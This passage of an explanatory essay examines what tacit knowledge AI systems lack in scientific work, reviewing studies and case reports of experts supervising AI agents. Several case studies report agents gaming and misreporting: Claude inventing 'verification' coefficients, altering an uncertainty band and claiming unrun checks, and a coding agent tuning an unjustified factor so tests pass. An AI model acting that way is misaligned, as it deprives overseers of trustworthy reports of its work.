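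Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced workers, and close to zero for the best. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. (Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 14% and 34% in an earlier version of the paper, and both sets of figures are in circulation.) Managers decided who received the assistant first, which could have biased the results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a newer experiment at Alibaba that avoided this problem by assigning an assistant to customer-service staff at random. The staff who had it identified customers' problems sooner, finished chats faster and received higher ratings.

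Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool captured the tacit habits of the best workers, such as asking more questions before settling on a diagnosis, and spread them to everyone else. Three findings support this reading. Weaker workers began to write more like strong ones, and those who followed the tool's suggestions most closely gained the most. Some of the gain also persisted when the software was down, so people had apparently learned something.

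The same findings could also be explained without tacit knowledge. A link to the right technical document helps a newcomer work faster more than it helps a veteran who already knows what it says, but the company had already written that knowledge down. The assistant also improved workers' English, especially among those outside the United States, and a model learns good English from general text. Some suggestions were stock phrases such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", which a manager could have written down for workers. Strong workers presumably also find the right document and write clear English, so weaker workers would come to resemble them whichever explanation is correct.

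An experiment could separate these effects by giving one group of workers only the links, a second group suggestions from a model trained on average workers' chats, and a third group suggestions from a model trained on the best workers' chats. The difference between the second and third groups would measure how much of the best workers' practice the tool had passed on. In the existing study, the quality of the best workers' chats fell slightly when they used the tool, which is a hint that it captured less than all of their practice.

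Chat support also leaves an unusually complete record. The worker types everything the customer sees, and the company knows whether the problem was resolved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that even this record will get worse, because top workers who follow the suggestions contribute fewer solutions of their own for the next model to learn from.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes a more direct attempt to transfer tacit knowledge from experts to novices. A model studies the experts' decisions and writes an account of the knowledge behind them, which novices can then use. The paper claims success at both steps. If the claim holds up, a lab would get a written account it could read and correct, though the account would cover only the part of the skill that can be put into words.

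### What laboratories leave out of print

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the published literature, from which models learn science, lacks two kinds of knowledge. One is laboratory craft, such as which reagents vary between suppliers and which published protocols need an undocumented adjustment. The other is knowledge of failures, because journals prefer positive results and researchers leave abandoned approaches out of their papers. The paper's main example is the search for solid materials that could replace the liquid in a battery. Several groups may have tried a family of candidates and dropped it without publishing, and a model trained on every paper on the subject would not learn of those attempts.

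This is hard to dispute as a description of journals, and it agrees with what Collins heard about the TEA laser, but it is less clear how much it limits models. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues, who trained a model on unpublished records of failed attempts to make crystals. The model chose better conditions for making new compounds than experienced chemists did. So a model can learn from failures if it is given the records. They are missing from training data mostly because of decisions about what to publish, and a single laboratory could release its own notebooks without waiting for the journals.

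Bisht and colleagues reject the usual reply that larger models will do better, arguing that more successes can't teach what failures would have taught. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Ding and Li, in which language models working in a simulated laboratory extended known results but missed anomalies that should have made them drop a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues conclude that a corpus of successes can't teach a model when to give up. The experiment is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it, since the models could have failed for other reasons, and untrained people are also bad at giving up hypotheses.

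A model can also generate its own failures. Bisht and colleagues recommend training on simulators, such as programs that calculate how molecules move, where a system can repeatedly try things that don't work and gain experience that no human had to record. But a simulator contains only the physics its builders put in, so the system would learn nothing there about a bad batch from one supplier. For that kind of practical knowledge, Bisht and colleagues propose video of laboratory procedures with notes by experienced researchers, which they admit would be expensive and hard to standardise.

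### A trial with novices

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a trial that bears on whether a model has practical craft to pass on, though it may not settle the question. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do biology tasks in a laboratory with either mid-2025 language models or only the internet. The main measure was completing the core tasks, and 5.2% of those with the models succeeded, against 6.6% of those without.

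The result makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent experimenters, but it provides little evidence about smaller effects. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other. Even if the models had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had at best about a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

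The result also doesn't show that the novices failed for lack of tacit skill. They may have run out of time, asked the wrong questions or followed bad advice. The model might also have the relevant knowledge but be unable to apply it, because a novice who doesn't know that her cells look unhealthy won't mention it, whereas an experienced technician standing next to her would see it. To find out whether the obstacle is the model's knowledge or the novice's description, researchers could give a third group a camera that sends video to the model, and a fourth group a human expert who can communicate only by text. If the expert's group also did badly, most of the difficulty would come from communicating by text.

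### Hunches and fixed weights

Lee accepts that models have a great deal of implicit knowledge, but objects that they acquire almost all of it during training. A scientist's brain keeps changing while she works, so a vague sense that something is off may become an idea a week later. A model's weights stay fixed while it works, which Lee thinks greatly reduces its ability to form new hunches from what it sees. It could recognise his prose because he had published so much before its training, but it could not learn a new author's style in the same way.

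Agents try to make up for this by taking notes. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Lee quotes, says admiringly that "your agent is just its files". Lee compares the arrangement to an office that hires a different temp every week. Each temp is well trained and leaves careful notes for the next, but anything a temp senses and can't put into words is lost at the end of the week. He thinks this would do for a receptionist but not for someone whose work depends on years of accumulated context. Notes can also lose things that are easy to say. One woman asked her agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any. The software dropped the second instruction when it condensed the conversation, and the agent began deleting emails.

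Lee considers the reply that agents, because they read so fast, can repeat the cycle of reading, acting and writing hundreds of times while a person does it once. He grants that this will take them further than his office comparison suggests, but he does not accept that it will let them do jobs in which people build up hunches over many years.

A stronger reply is that an agent can save examples as well as descriptions. If the first temp can't explain what a loose cable looks like, he can leave 50 traces of loose cables and 50 of storms, and the next temp may develop the same intuition by studying them. People pass on tacit skills in much this way. But somebody has to know which examples to keep. A hunch about the cables may have come from an odd sound in the pump room that no one thought worth saving.

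Researchers can also measure how much a model learns from examples in its context window. Adapting Lee's own test, they could take a writer who began publishing after a model's training ended, put ten of her essays in the window, and ask the model to pick out an eleventh from a set of similar pieces. Repeating this with different numbers of essays, and comparing the results with those for writers in the training data, would show how far learning from the window falls short of learning in training. Lee gives no such figures, so his claim that the ability is "greatly reduced" is plausible but rests on his impression of how the models behave.

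Bisht and colleagues offer some evidence that better note-keeping software won't be enough. They cite Ríos-García and colleagues, who analyzed more than 25,000 runs by scientific agents and found that the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the software around it for 1.5%. The second figure depends on which software the study compared, and a system designed to save examples could do better. But if that figure holds more widely, improvement will have to come mainly from the models. Developers train new models regularly, and a reader of Lee's article points out in a comment that a task can enter the next model's training. That helps with tasks common enough for a developer to include, but a lab with six gauges would have to train a model itself.

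### Science as conversation

Collins's objection would remain even if a model could keep learning. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (September 2026), he argues that intelligence, like the collective tacit knowledge he described earlier, belongs to groups more than to individual brains. The article's introduction adds that scientists at the frontier have to invent new language for problems nobody foresaw, which a system outside their community can't do. Collins makes an exception for fields he calls hypernormal, such as molecular biology, where scientists agree on what exists and what counts as a result. In those fields, as in chess, a computer can explore further than people have the stamina to.

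*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the fuller argument. Collins had once sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the design of their detectors. It looked professional, but they decided not to pursue it, partly because they didn't know the journal or the author and the style was typical of people who reject relativity. They had learned to judge such things largely by talking to each other, in groups that outsiders can't join. A model reads only what physicists write, and they have written almost nothing about an idea when it is new.

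Collins and Thorne tested models on a question that nobody had discussed in print. They adapted the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show in which a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the others. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant doubles her chance of getting the car by switching to the remaining door. Collins and Thorne set the game after the apocalypse and asked whether she should switch. In April 2025, all 20 models they tried answered yes. The ten people whose answers they counted all mentioned that a survivor might prefer the goat.

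The contrast is striking, but the test is small. Six of the 20 models were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Gemini, so they were not 20 independent attempts. Collins and Thorne received 14 human answers and discarded four, two of them because they gave no explanation. They expect models to pass within a year or two, and say this will be because people have written about the puzzle or developers have put in the answer by hand, so a later success could hardly count against their view. After ChatGPT had learned to handle a version of the puzzle with glass doors, Collins kept the doors opaque and had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. The model handled this perfectly, an awkward result that he and Thorne find puzzling. A fairer test would use many unpublished variations and check whether newer models pass more of them at the first attempt.

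Collins and Thorne also concede more than the title of Collins's article suggests. They accept that developers could add speech to the training data, and they can imagine placing a model among gravitational-wave physicists to listen, as Collins did for 45 years. The model would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but Collins lacked one too, and he came to understand a good deal of the field. Their remaining worry is that scientific groups control who takes part in their discussions, while a model trained on all recorded speech would learn from cranks as well as experts. That is a reason to choose the recordings carefully, which a laboratory could do by recording only its own meetings.

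A model can easily make up a new word, but it is hard to divide up a subject in a way that other scientists find useful enough to adopt. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* agrees that current systems are better at predicting within an existing framework than at replacing it, but says developers should build AI that helps people find new conceptual vocabularies. If the model proposes vocabularies and scientists decide which to adopt, it doesn't need to be a full member of their community. This answers Collins's argument for systems that work with scientists, but not for systems meant to replace them.

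Collins and Thorne's most durable point is that models lag behind experts. Once a practice has settled, people write it down and models can learn it, as happened with the short lead on the TEA laser. By then, experts have developed new practices that exist only in conversation. Better models and more recordings could shorten this delay but cannot eliminate it, because experts keep learning.

### Recording the bench

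A start-up called Transfyr is trying to shorten the delay by recording laboratory work as it happens. The New York Times (2026) describes Transfyr's laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where most of the scientists wear cameras on headbands and three other cameras point down at each workstation. People narrate their work quietly into microphones instead of writing in notebooks. The system also collects data from the equipment and tracks supplies, down to the lot numbers of the gloves. AI models recognise the objects and actions in the video and write a sentence describing every few seconds of it.

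Its most interesting find so far concerns Charlie Low, a technician with a reputation for getting experiments to work. When she extracted RNA from cells, she unknowingly let one reaction run for 120 seconds instead of 90, because she started her timer after the reaction had begun. The extra time improved the result. An interviewer could not have learned this from her, because she would have said 90 seconds, but timing the reaction was enough to reveal it.

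A recording alone isn't enough to show which details matter. If the system logs 1,000 features of a procedure and none of them has any effect, about 50 will still appear linked to success at the usual 5% significance threshold. The laboratory therefore has to test the features it suspects, for instance by running the reaction for 90 seconds and 120 seconds in random order. Such tests are quick for an RNA extraction but slow for an experiment that takes three months. Cameras also miss some details, such as how firmly someone presses or what a culture smells like.

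The evidence that the method helps science is still a few anecdotes, largely from the company and its collaborators. Brian Nosek, who studies replication at the University of Virginia, likes the attempt to record everything but wants a proper trial. He suggests tracking half of the experiments in 50 laboratories and comparing their progress with the rest. Assigning experiments to the two halves at random would be best, since laboratories might otherwise track the ones they cared about most. Collins is optimistic about Transfyr because the company works in molecular biology, but he doubts that recording will reveal much in fields where scientists still disagree about which experiments are informative.

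### Judgement or popularity?

Scientists also struggle to explain how they decide which experiments are worth doing, a skill they often call taste. Open peer reviews contain some of these judgments, and Bisht and colleagues propose training models on them, especially on reviews of research proposals, because those reviewers had to judge an idea without knowing the results. Citation counts would provide far more data. A model could learn from pairs of papers to predict which one scientists cited more, just as a reward model learns from pairs of answers.

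Such a model would have the same trouble with hidden context as any other reward model. A competent paper in a field with thousands of researchers may collect 50 citations while an excellent one in a field of 20 people collects ten, so a model trained on raw counts would partly learn the size of fields. Comparing only papers from the same field and year would remove that effect, but not the influence of a famous author or a fashionable method. Reviews contain reasons, but they record what reviewers thought at the time. In 1982 Daniel Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. His colleagues were hostile for years, and a model that perfectly predicted the field's opinion would have recommended dropping the work that won him the Nobel Prize 29 years after the discovery.

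Bisht and colleagues think that models already lean too far towards consensus, partly because developers train them on what human raters prefer. They asked 12 models from four companies to propose hypotheses that would extend about 100 recent papers in materials science and biology. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models, instead of ten from one model, raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology. The models seem to share much of their taste. But any two hypotheses that extend the same paper will be somewhat similar. Repeating the exercise with ten scientists would show how much of the similarity is specific to models.

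A model's taste can fairly depend in part on reputation, since the physicists who set aside the fringe paper relied on the journal and the author's record. Scientists have to use such signals because they can't read everything. But a model that had learned only the signals would be of little use to someone choosing a research problem, because a problem has no journal or citation count yet. One could test for this by training a model on reviews and citations up to a certain year, with authors and journals hidden, and asking it about work whose standing later rose or fell a great deal. Its answers could be compared with those of a simple formula based only on the topic's popularity at the time. If the model beat the formula at picking out neglected work that later proved important, without also favouring a lot of work that deserved its neglect, it would have learned something about judgement.

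## What did experts have to supply when AI systems did research?

Several scientists have given real research to an AI system and described what they had to add. Their accounts are better evidence of what knowledge AI systems lack than general opinions about what AI can't do, but the opinions are a useful place to start because they show where scientists expect trouble.

### What scientists say in interviews

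Anthropic (2025) interviewed 125 scientists about their use of AI. It recruited them through crowdworking platforms, but all of them had another main job. Their fields included physics, chemistry, chemical engineering, data science and more than 50 other disciplines. Claude ran each interview by text in 10 to 15 minutes, and a separate AI tool grouped the answers into themes. Trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of the interviews. One mathematician said that verifying the output cancelled out the time saved, meaning $R$ was about as large as $T$.

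Scientists mostly mentioned tacit knowledge as a reason not to fear for their jobs. A microbiologist described a bacterial strain that needed a new step whenever the cells reached a particular colour. The microbiologist said the differences "have to be seen to be understood" and that written instructions seldom mention them. A mechanical engineer said AI was good at designing experiments, but the ideal design was often impossible with the money, time and specimens available. The engineer could state those limits in a sentence, while the microbiologist would have to show somebody the cells. Anthropic doesn't report how many scientists raised either problem.

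A short written interview is a poor way to find tacit knowledge, because people report only what they think to mention. Anthropic also warns that crowdworkers may be more positive about AI than other people, and that people may answer differently when an AI system asks them about AI.

Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Desk*, studied fewer people more closely. They interviewed 12 laboratory and field scientists in areas such as nuclear fusion, neuroscience, biochemistry and primate behaviour, recruited through emails, word of mouth and introductions from other participants. Each interview lasted 45 minutes or more and took place at the scientist's bench or field site where possible. The researchers then sorted the transcripts into themes.

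The researchers' most common reason for avoiding AI in physical work was that a mistake could have serious consequences. One neuroscientist's surgery on a rat takes at least eight hours and follows months of training the animal. A second reason was that some couldn't take a phone or laptop into the room where they worked. The third was that the work relied on tacit knowledge. A field roboticist got no help from ChatGPT because she couldn't describe how her robot was moving. A primate researcher could tell about 15 chimpanzees apart by sight. A biochemist said that AI couldn't plan a whole experiment because it didn't have information about how the lab's workstations fitted together, and a fusion scientist spoke of "a lot of tribal knowledge".

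Some of these problems would be easier to solve than others. The biochemist could draw a map of the lab and list the steps at each station, and the roboticist could send a video instead of a description. The chimpanzee case is harder, like that of the loose cable in the stream data, because the researcher's skill lies in the recognition itself. Hou and colleagues also list "cost of explaining > cost of fixing" among the difficulties, and a neuroengineer told them that some lab tasks come up only once, so training an AI system to do them isn't worth it.

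Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the scientists they studied were mostly early in their careers, came from the United States and Western Europe, and were probably more open to AI than average. The team couldn't watch them at work, so the scientists acted out their procedures instead. Most participants knew AI mainly as a chatbot, so the limits they described are partly those of typing into a chat window, often while wearing gloves.

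### A physics paper written through prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic published a much fuller account of what one expert supplied, written by Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he had Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a particle physics calculation and write the paper. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris when an electron and a positron collide. The usual approximations break down at one point in its distribution, and the paper aimed to correct the prediction there. He chose a problem with established methods that would suit a second-year graduate student, and he was confident he could solve it himself.

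Schwartz allowed himself only text prompts, so he had to put everything he contributed into words. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, though he could pass on work by other models.

He first asked for the whole paper with a one-paragraph prompt. In it, he named the problem and the level of precision, and asked for a derivation of the central formula, a comparison with earlier results, numerical checks against a particular program, and a final plot with uncertainty bands. Another specialist would probably have understood what he wanted. He tried it on all the leading models, and every one failed.

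Schwartz then asked Claude, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 for plans and had the models combine the best parts. Claude divided the result into 102 tasks in seven stages, so the models did most of the breaking down of the project. Claude wrote a summary of each task in its own file, which let it look up earlier results instead of relying on its context window. After three days it had produced a 20-page draft that looked professional.

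The draft's factorisation formula, which splits the calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately, was wrong, and all the later results depended on it. Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz also missed the error at first, because the formula looked natural. He needed hours to confirm it, but only two sentences to tell Claude which part was wrong and that it needed to derive a new function from first principles. Claude then repaired the formula and recalculated what followed from it.

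He also had to name the standard checks that Claude should run, such as comparing the result with simpler calculations in the limits where the two should agree. Claude had not identified which checks to use, but after a brief mention it carried out each one in about five minutes. Every check exposed more bugs.

Claude didn't reliably follow everything he supplied. The paper used a few non-standard conventions, and Claude kept reverting to the textbook versions even after writing his down. He also gave it examples of the prose he wanted, but it couldn't match his style, so he alternated between correcting individual sentences and accepting choppy text. The stream lab could have the same trouble with its rule for duplicate readings, because one line in a skill file may not override a strong default.

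Most of Schwartz's difficulties, however, came from Claude's errors and its claims to have checked things it hadn't. When he asked for an uncertainty band that combined three sources of uncertainty, Claude dropped one because the variations seemed too large, and then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. It also wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper. Schwartz put a rule in Claude's instruction file against phrases that skip steps, and told it to write "I don't know" when it couldn't show a calculation. He found that such files helped only a little. Having GPT and Gemini check the work helped more, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms.

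The paper went through 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that the work would have taken him three to five months without AI, and one to two years with a student. The developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged a similar comparison, so his estimates should be treated with some caution, but the two weeks it took is so much shorter than three months that he probably did save time. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the account. It contains too many embarrassing details to be mere advertising, but Anthropic would have had less reason to publish a project that failed.

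### Thirty-three sessions on the wrong design

Nguyen (2026) kept a more systematic record in *Physics Is All You Need?*. Nguyen, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for 12 working days and 57 sessions while it wrote about 2,100 lines of code for predicting how galaxies cluster. The agent could test its numbers against the output of an established program that did the same calculation. Of the 15 events he documented, Nguyen counted ten problems that the agent resolved alone, two that he sped up by noticing numbers of the wrong size, and three that needed his judgement.

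The costliest problem concerned a faint ripple that sound waves in the early universe left in the distribution of galaxies. Large-scale motions have since blurred it. In the observed positions of galaxies, the strength of the blurring depends on direction:

$$\Sigma^2(\mu) = \big(1 + f(2+f)\mu^2\big)\,\sigma_v^2 + f^2\mu^2(\mu^2 - 1)\,\sigma_{\text{BAO}}^2$$

Here $\mu$ is 0 across the line of sight and 1 along it, $f$ is the rate at which cosmic structure grows, and the two $\sigma^2$ terms set the size of the effect. The formula gives $\sigma_v^2$ at $\mu = 0$ and $(1+f)^2\sigma_v^2$ at $\mu = 1$. If $f$ is 0.7, the value along the line of sight is nearly three times the value across it.

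The established program contained a simple version of the blurring, which was the same in every direction, and a more complicated version that depended on direction. The agent found both at the start and designed its code around the simple one, which was reasonable given the tests it had to pass. It then spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients. Each adjustment improved some outputs and made others worse, and the errors stayed between 8% and 86%.

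Nguyen asked the agent in general terms whether its design could represent the physics, and the agent reaffirmed the design. He then brought up direction-dependent blurring and proposed a new structure for the code. The agent implemented it in one session, and the errors fell to 1–2%. He doesn't know whether pointing the agent to the other part of the program would have worked as well, because he didn't try it.

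Two outputs still failed their tests. The agent multiplied one of the terms by a number, $\alpha$, and searched for a value that brought every error below 1%, settling on 0.27. All the tests then passed, but $\alpha$ corresponded to nothing in the theory and would have given wrong predictions for a universe with different parameters. Nguyen asked whether $\alpha$ came from a derivation or from the established program, and the agent confirmed that it came from neither. The correct fix took three lines of code and didn't need a tuned number.

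The project's written rules had banned "fudge factors" from the beginning. Nguyen says that the agent followed the literal rule but missed its principle, because it treated $\alpha$ as a free parameter in an existing formula. That seems generous, since the rule was aimed at corrections tuned to make a test pass, and the agent had found 0.27 by searching for a value that made the test pass. On either reading, the agent had the rule in its instructions and still made the mistake. Ryle's argument about rules predicts this kind of failure, because a reader also has to recognise that a rule applies to the case at hand.

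Nguyen concludes that how he supervised the agent mattered more than the model's capability. His project can't establish that, because he didn't repeat it with a stronger model or weaker supervision. He also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the record doesn't show how often his suggestions would have made things worse. His classification relies partly on memory, and he accepts that a stricter count would give 13 or 14 events.

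### Context, judgement and error

Only some of these interventions are evidence about specification. If Schwartz's conventions are missing from the prompt, he has left out context. If Claude doesn't know which checks are worth running, it lacks a judgement about what matters, which Schwartz might or might not be able to state in advance. But when Claude invents a coefficient, his instructions are not at fault, since nobody should need to ask for real coefficients. The table sorts the interventions in both cases this way. It counts each kind of problem Schwartz describes once and uses Nguyen's list of events.

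| | Schwartz, kinds of problem | Nguyen, recorded events |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 3: conventions, prose style, layout of figures | 0 |
| Judgement of what matters | 3: order of the work, which checks to run, where to start a derivation | 3: the redesign, the rejection of $\alpha$, how to measure errors near zero |
| Plain error or false claim of checking | 12, including the copied formula, the altered uncertainty band and the invented coefficients | 12: eleven mistakes in code or formulas, and the introduction of $\alpha$ |

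The columns count different things, so the numbers shouldn't be added together. Some entries could also fit in other columns. The copied formula was an error, but Schwartz needed a good deal of judgement to find it. Nguyen's agent worked out by itself how to measure errors near zero, so the expert did not supply that. Even if a few entries were moved, most of the problems in both cases would still be errors that a clearer request would not have prevented.

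Nguyen's agent fixed most of its own mistakes by comparing its numbers with the established program's, but one missing judgement about the design held it up for 33 of the 57 sessions. Schwartz had no such program for his final result and had to check every step himself, so errors took him far more time than they took Nguyen.

Little context was missing, partly because of the projects chosen. Schwartz picked a problem with established methods, and Nguyen was rebuilding software whose source code the agent could read, so much of what a newcomer would need to know was already in print or in the code. Nguyen had also set up the tests and rules before the agent wrote any code, so the context they provided doesn't appear in a list of later interventions. A table for the stream lab's data would look very different, because no paper or program mentions gauge 4.

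In each case, the expert pointed to something the model already knew or could easily have looked up. Claude could run the standard checks once Schwartz named them, and Nguyen's agent had read the more complicated version of the program before choosing the simpler one.

Jaffe, a cosmologist, describes a similar experience in *What My Thirty-Year-Old Algorithm Taught an AI*. His first project with Claude needed little expert help. He knew exactly what he wanted from a reanalysis of Planck satellite data, and he gave Claude a draft paper and the public data and code. Claude took a few hours to finish a job that he thought would have taken him a few days.

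Jaffe's second project was harder. A program that he and his colleagues had written kept failing its own consistency tests on data from about 1% of the sky. After a long detour that didn't solve the problem, Jaffe suggested grouping some of the unknown numbers into "bands". He drew the idea from his experience with an algorithm that he and two colleagues had developed about 30 years earlier. The grouping worked after many iterations, during which Claude sometimes claimed success too soon. Claude had written a new version of the old algorithm during the same project, so it may have been able to come up with the idea alone, but Jaffe doesn't know whether it would have. His account is a short blog post without a log, so others can't judge either.

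Hints like these take a minute or less to write, but an expert may need decades of work to know which one to give. Some could still go into the instructions beforehand, for example in a skill file that lists a field's standard checks. Nguyen suggests making the agent state what physical quantity each tuned number represents, and calling in a person after five to ten sessions without steady progress. The general advice to reconsider the design could also have been in the instructions from the first day, but it didn't work when Nguyen gave it. It is much harder to write down beforehand which piece of physics the agent will overlook, because that depends on where it gets stuck. For this kind of help, an expert who looks in every few days may be more useful than a longer prompt.

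### Unpublished questions, graded by the people who asked them

In these three cases, an expert was available throughout. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested how agents do without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took a central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The original authors wrote the questions and some background for the agents, without hinting at which approaches were promising. Each agent had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and separate computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

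One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector for a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The detector had to warn when the model became less accurate on new data, without access to the right answers.

The agents did the engineering almost entirely by themselves. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing environments, and the only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that ran them. The researchers who wrote the agents' background material found that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches, so the background was apparently enough for a sensible start. But the researchers gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

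The reviewer of the personality paper found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent appeared to have picked its five main traits by hand, its training data were small and poorly justified, and one of its measures might have been circular. In the detector paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could help, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". He found one respectable result, a test that beat two existing methods, but only on artificial changes to the data. On real changes, the test's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both reviewers also complained that the writing made it hard to tell what the agent had done.

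Missing context explains little of this, because the agents didn't always follow the instructions they had. OpenAI's models didn't either when they were tested against their own specification. The detector's instructions called for a contribution that depended on what was special about this type of model, but the agent's best result was a test that used only the model's predictions, so it didn't depend on the model's type. Both papers also exceeded the page limit in the instructions. One agent planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000.

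The agents had also received most of the criticism in advance. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never accepted one and raised many of the objections that Kirgis and colleagues later made. But the reviewer listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing the approach. They lacked a sense of which faults were fatal. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewer may not have been very discerning, since a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about two bad papers.

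The study has some limits, most of which Kirgis and colleagues discuss. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents had to produce a paper and weren't given the option to report finding nothing worth publishing. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence, which may have affected their choices. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw many of the same failures, although this agent found and used a dataset with real changes.

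The experiment also doesn't show how much help the agents would have needed. The experimenters could have tested this by sending each agent three sentences on the second day, perhaps saying that the artificial data would convince nobody. If the papers had then improved as much as Nguyen's code did, the agents would have needed only a little help, and it would have been easy to supply. If the agents had responded with another caveat, better access to experts would not have been enough.

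### Four attempts with little supervision

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave AI systems even more of the process, including coming up with the ideas. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled stages from the first idea to a paper outline, and Claude Code wrote the programs and the text. Models also reviewed and shortlisted the ideas, but people made the final choice after asking outside researchers for comments. People also stopped most of the failing experiments and helped edit the writing. Three of the four projects failed. The fourth, on why a method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards doesn't work well, was accepted at a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

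Some failures happened because the model went back to what was common in its training data, even after the expert had stated the missing context, sometimes repeatedly. A project on cooperation needed software for simulating the card game Hanabi, and the coding agent kept installing a well-known version that nobody maintains any more. It returned to that version after being told to use another, even when fixing an error unrelated to the choice of software. Schwartz had the same problem getting a model to follow stated conventions.

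Agents also abandoned the central idea of a project when it became difficult. One agent was supposed to combine a particular kind of planning with a model of an unpredictable environment. Training was so slow that the agent completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour, so it replaced the planning method with a simpler, standard one. It then compared the new system with the baseline in a game so easy that neither ever failed, which made the hypothesis untestable. A researcher would probably have noticed that the substitution removed the reason for doing the experiment. The original request contained the idea but may not have made clear which part was essential.

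Before the experiments, Trehan and Chopra asked the researchers whose papers were behind each idea for comments. One idea was to train a system on how a vision model perceives an image instead of on the image's pixels. A researcher replied that this "was one of the first things" he and his colleagues had tried, and that such methods can lose the fine detail needed for control. Bisht and colleagues complain that journals leave out this kind of failed attempt, and here a single enquiry uncovered one. The project went ahead and failed, but for other reasons, so the result doesn't show whether the warning was right.

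Trehan and Chopra found that naming particular datasets, libraries and methods during planning made the models fixate on outdated choices, so they advise keeping early instructions general and adding technical details later. Schwartz did well with a detailed plan from the start, but his plan divided up the work within a method that was already settled. Trehan and Chopra's agents were still choosing what to do, so the two experiences may be compatible.

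The models in this study date from 2025, and each idea got only one or two runs. Trehan and Chopra noted failures as they saw them instead of counting them systematically, and they made no controlled comparisons. Their report is good evidence that these failures happen, but we can learn little from it about how often they do.

### Would newer models need less help?

The cases cover less than a year but already show signs of improvement. In December 2025 Schwartz caught Claude Opus 4.5 altering plots and claiming checks that it hadn't done. Kirgis and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in the Opus 4.8 runs and found no evidence that the agents had misrepresented experiments in their papers. Helper agents did make up or misreport results five times, but the main agent caught each case. The projects were too different for a strict comparison. Still, developers can work on false claims of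 checking without knowing anything about a particular lab, so newer models are likely to improve.

Judgement shows less sign of improvement. Schwartz thinks models lack taste rather than creativity. By taste he means a sense of which paths might lead somewhere before anyone has followed them. Kirgis and colleagues list a lack of creative problem solving among their agents' faults, but the authors they worked with liked the agents' initial ideas. The trouble began when early experiments failed and the agents had to decide whether to repair the idea, test it properly or drop it. Some of Kirgis's coauthors would call this poor reasoning or getting locked into an approach, but under either description the agents chose badly among the options they had.

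Newer models may learn to make some of these choices, because the knowledge they depend on is often public. For instance, a model could start running a field's standard checks unprompted, since textbooks describe them. But it can't learn from public sources which conventions Schwartz will use in his next paper. If errors become rarer, supervisors will spend a larger share of their remaining effort supplying this kind of context, even if the amount they supply doesn't grow. Schwartz's experience suggests they may also have to check whether the model is still using it several drafts later.

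## Which scientific work can go ahead without the expert's context?

Schwartz and Nguyen supervised their agents closely for days or weeks. In 2026, AI companies also published results that agents had produced with almost no human input after the first message, and some of those messages were short. These results are the best evidence that an agent can often work without most of what an expert knows.

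Scientific work can usually go ahead without the expert's context when the problem meets three conditions. The problem can be stated completely, in a form that any specialist would read the same way. A proof checker, a reference program or a laboratory test can separate good answers from bad ones. Any background knowledge the statement assumes is public, so the model was trained on it or can look it up. The request "Clean this dataset and plot the result" does badly on all three. It could mean many things, no program can check whether the data are clean enough, and only the lab knows about gauge 4.

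Anthropic recommends letting an AI agent work for long periods with little supervision on scientific computing tasks that have clear criteria for success, such as translating an old Fortran program into a modern language. The old program is an unusually good specification because it contains even the conventions its programmers never explained, and the agent can compare its output with the original's.

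### Research mathematics from a single prompt

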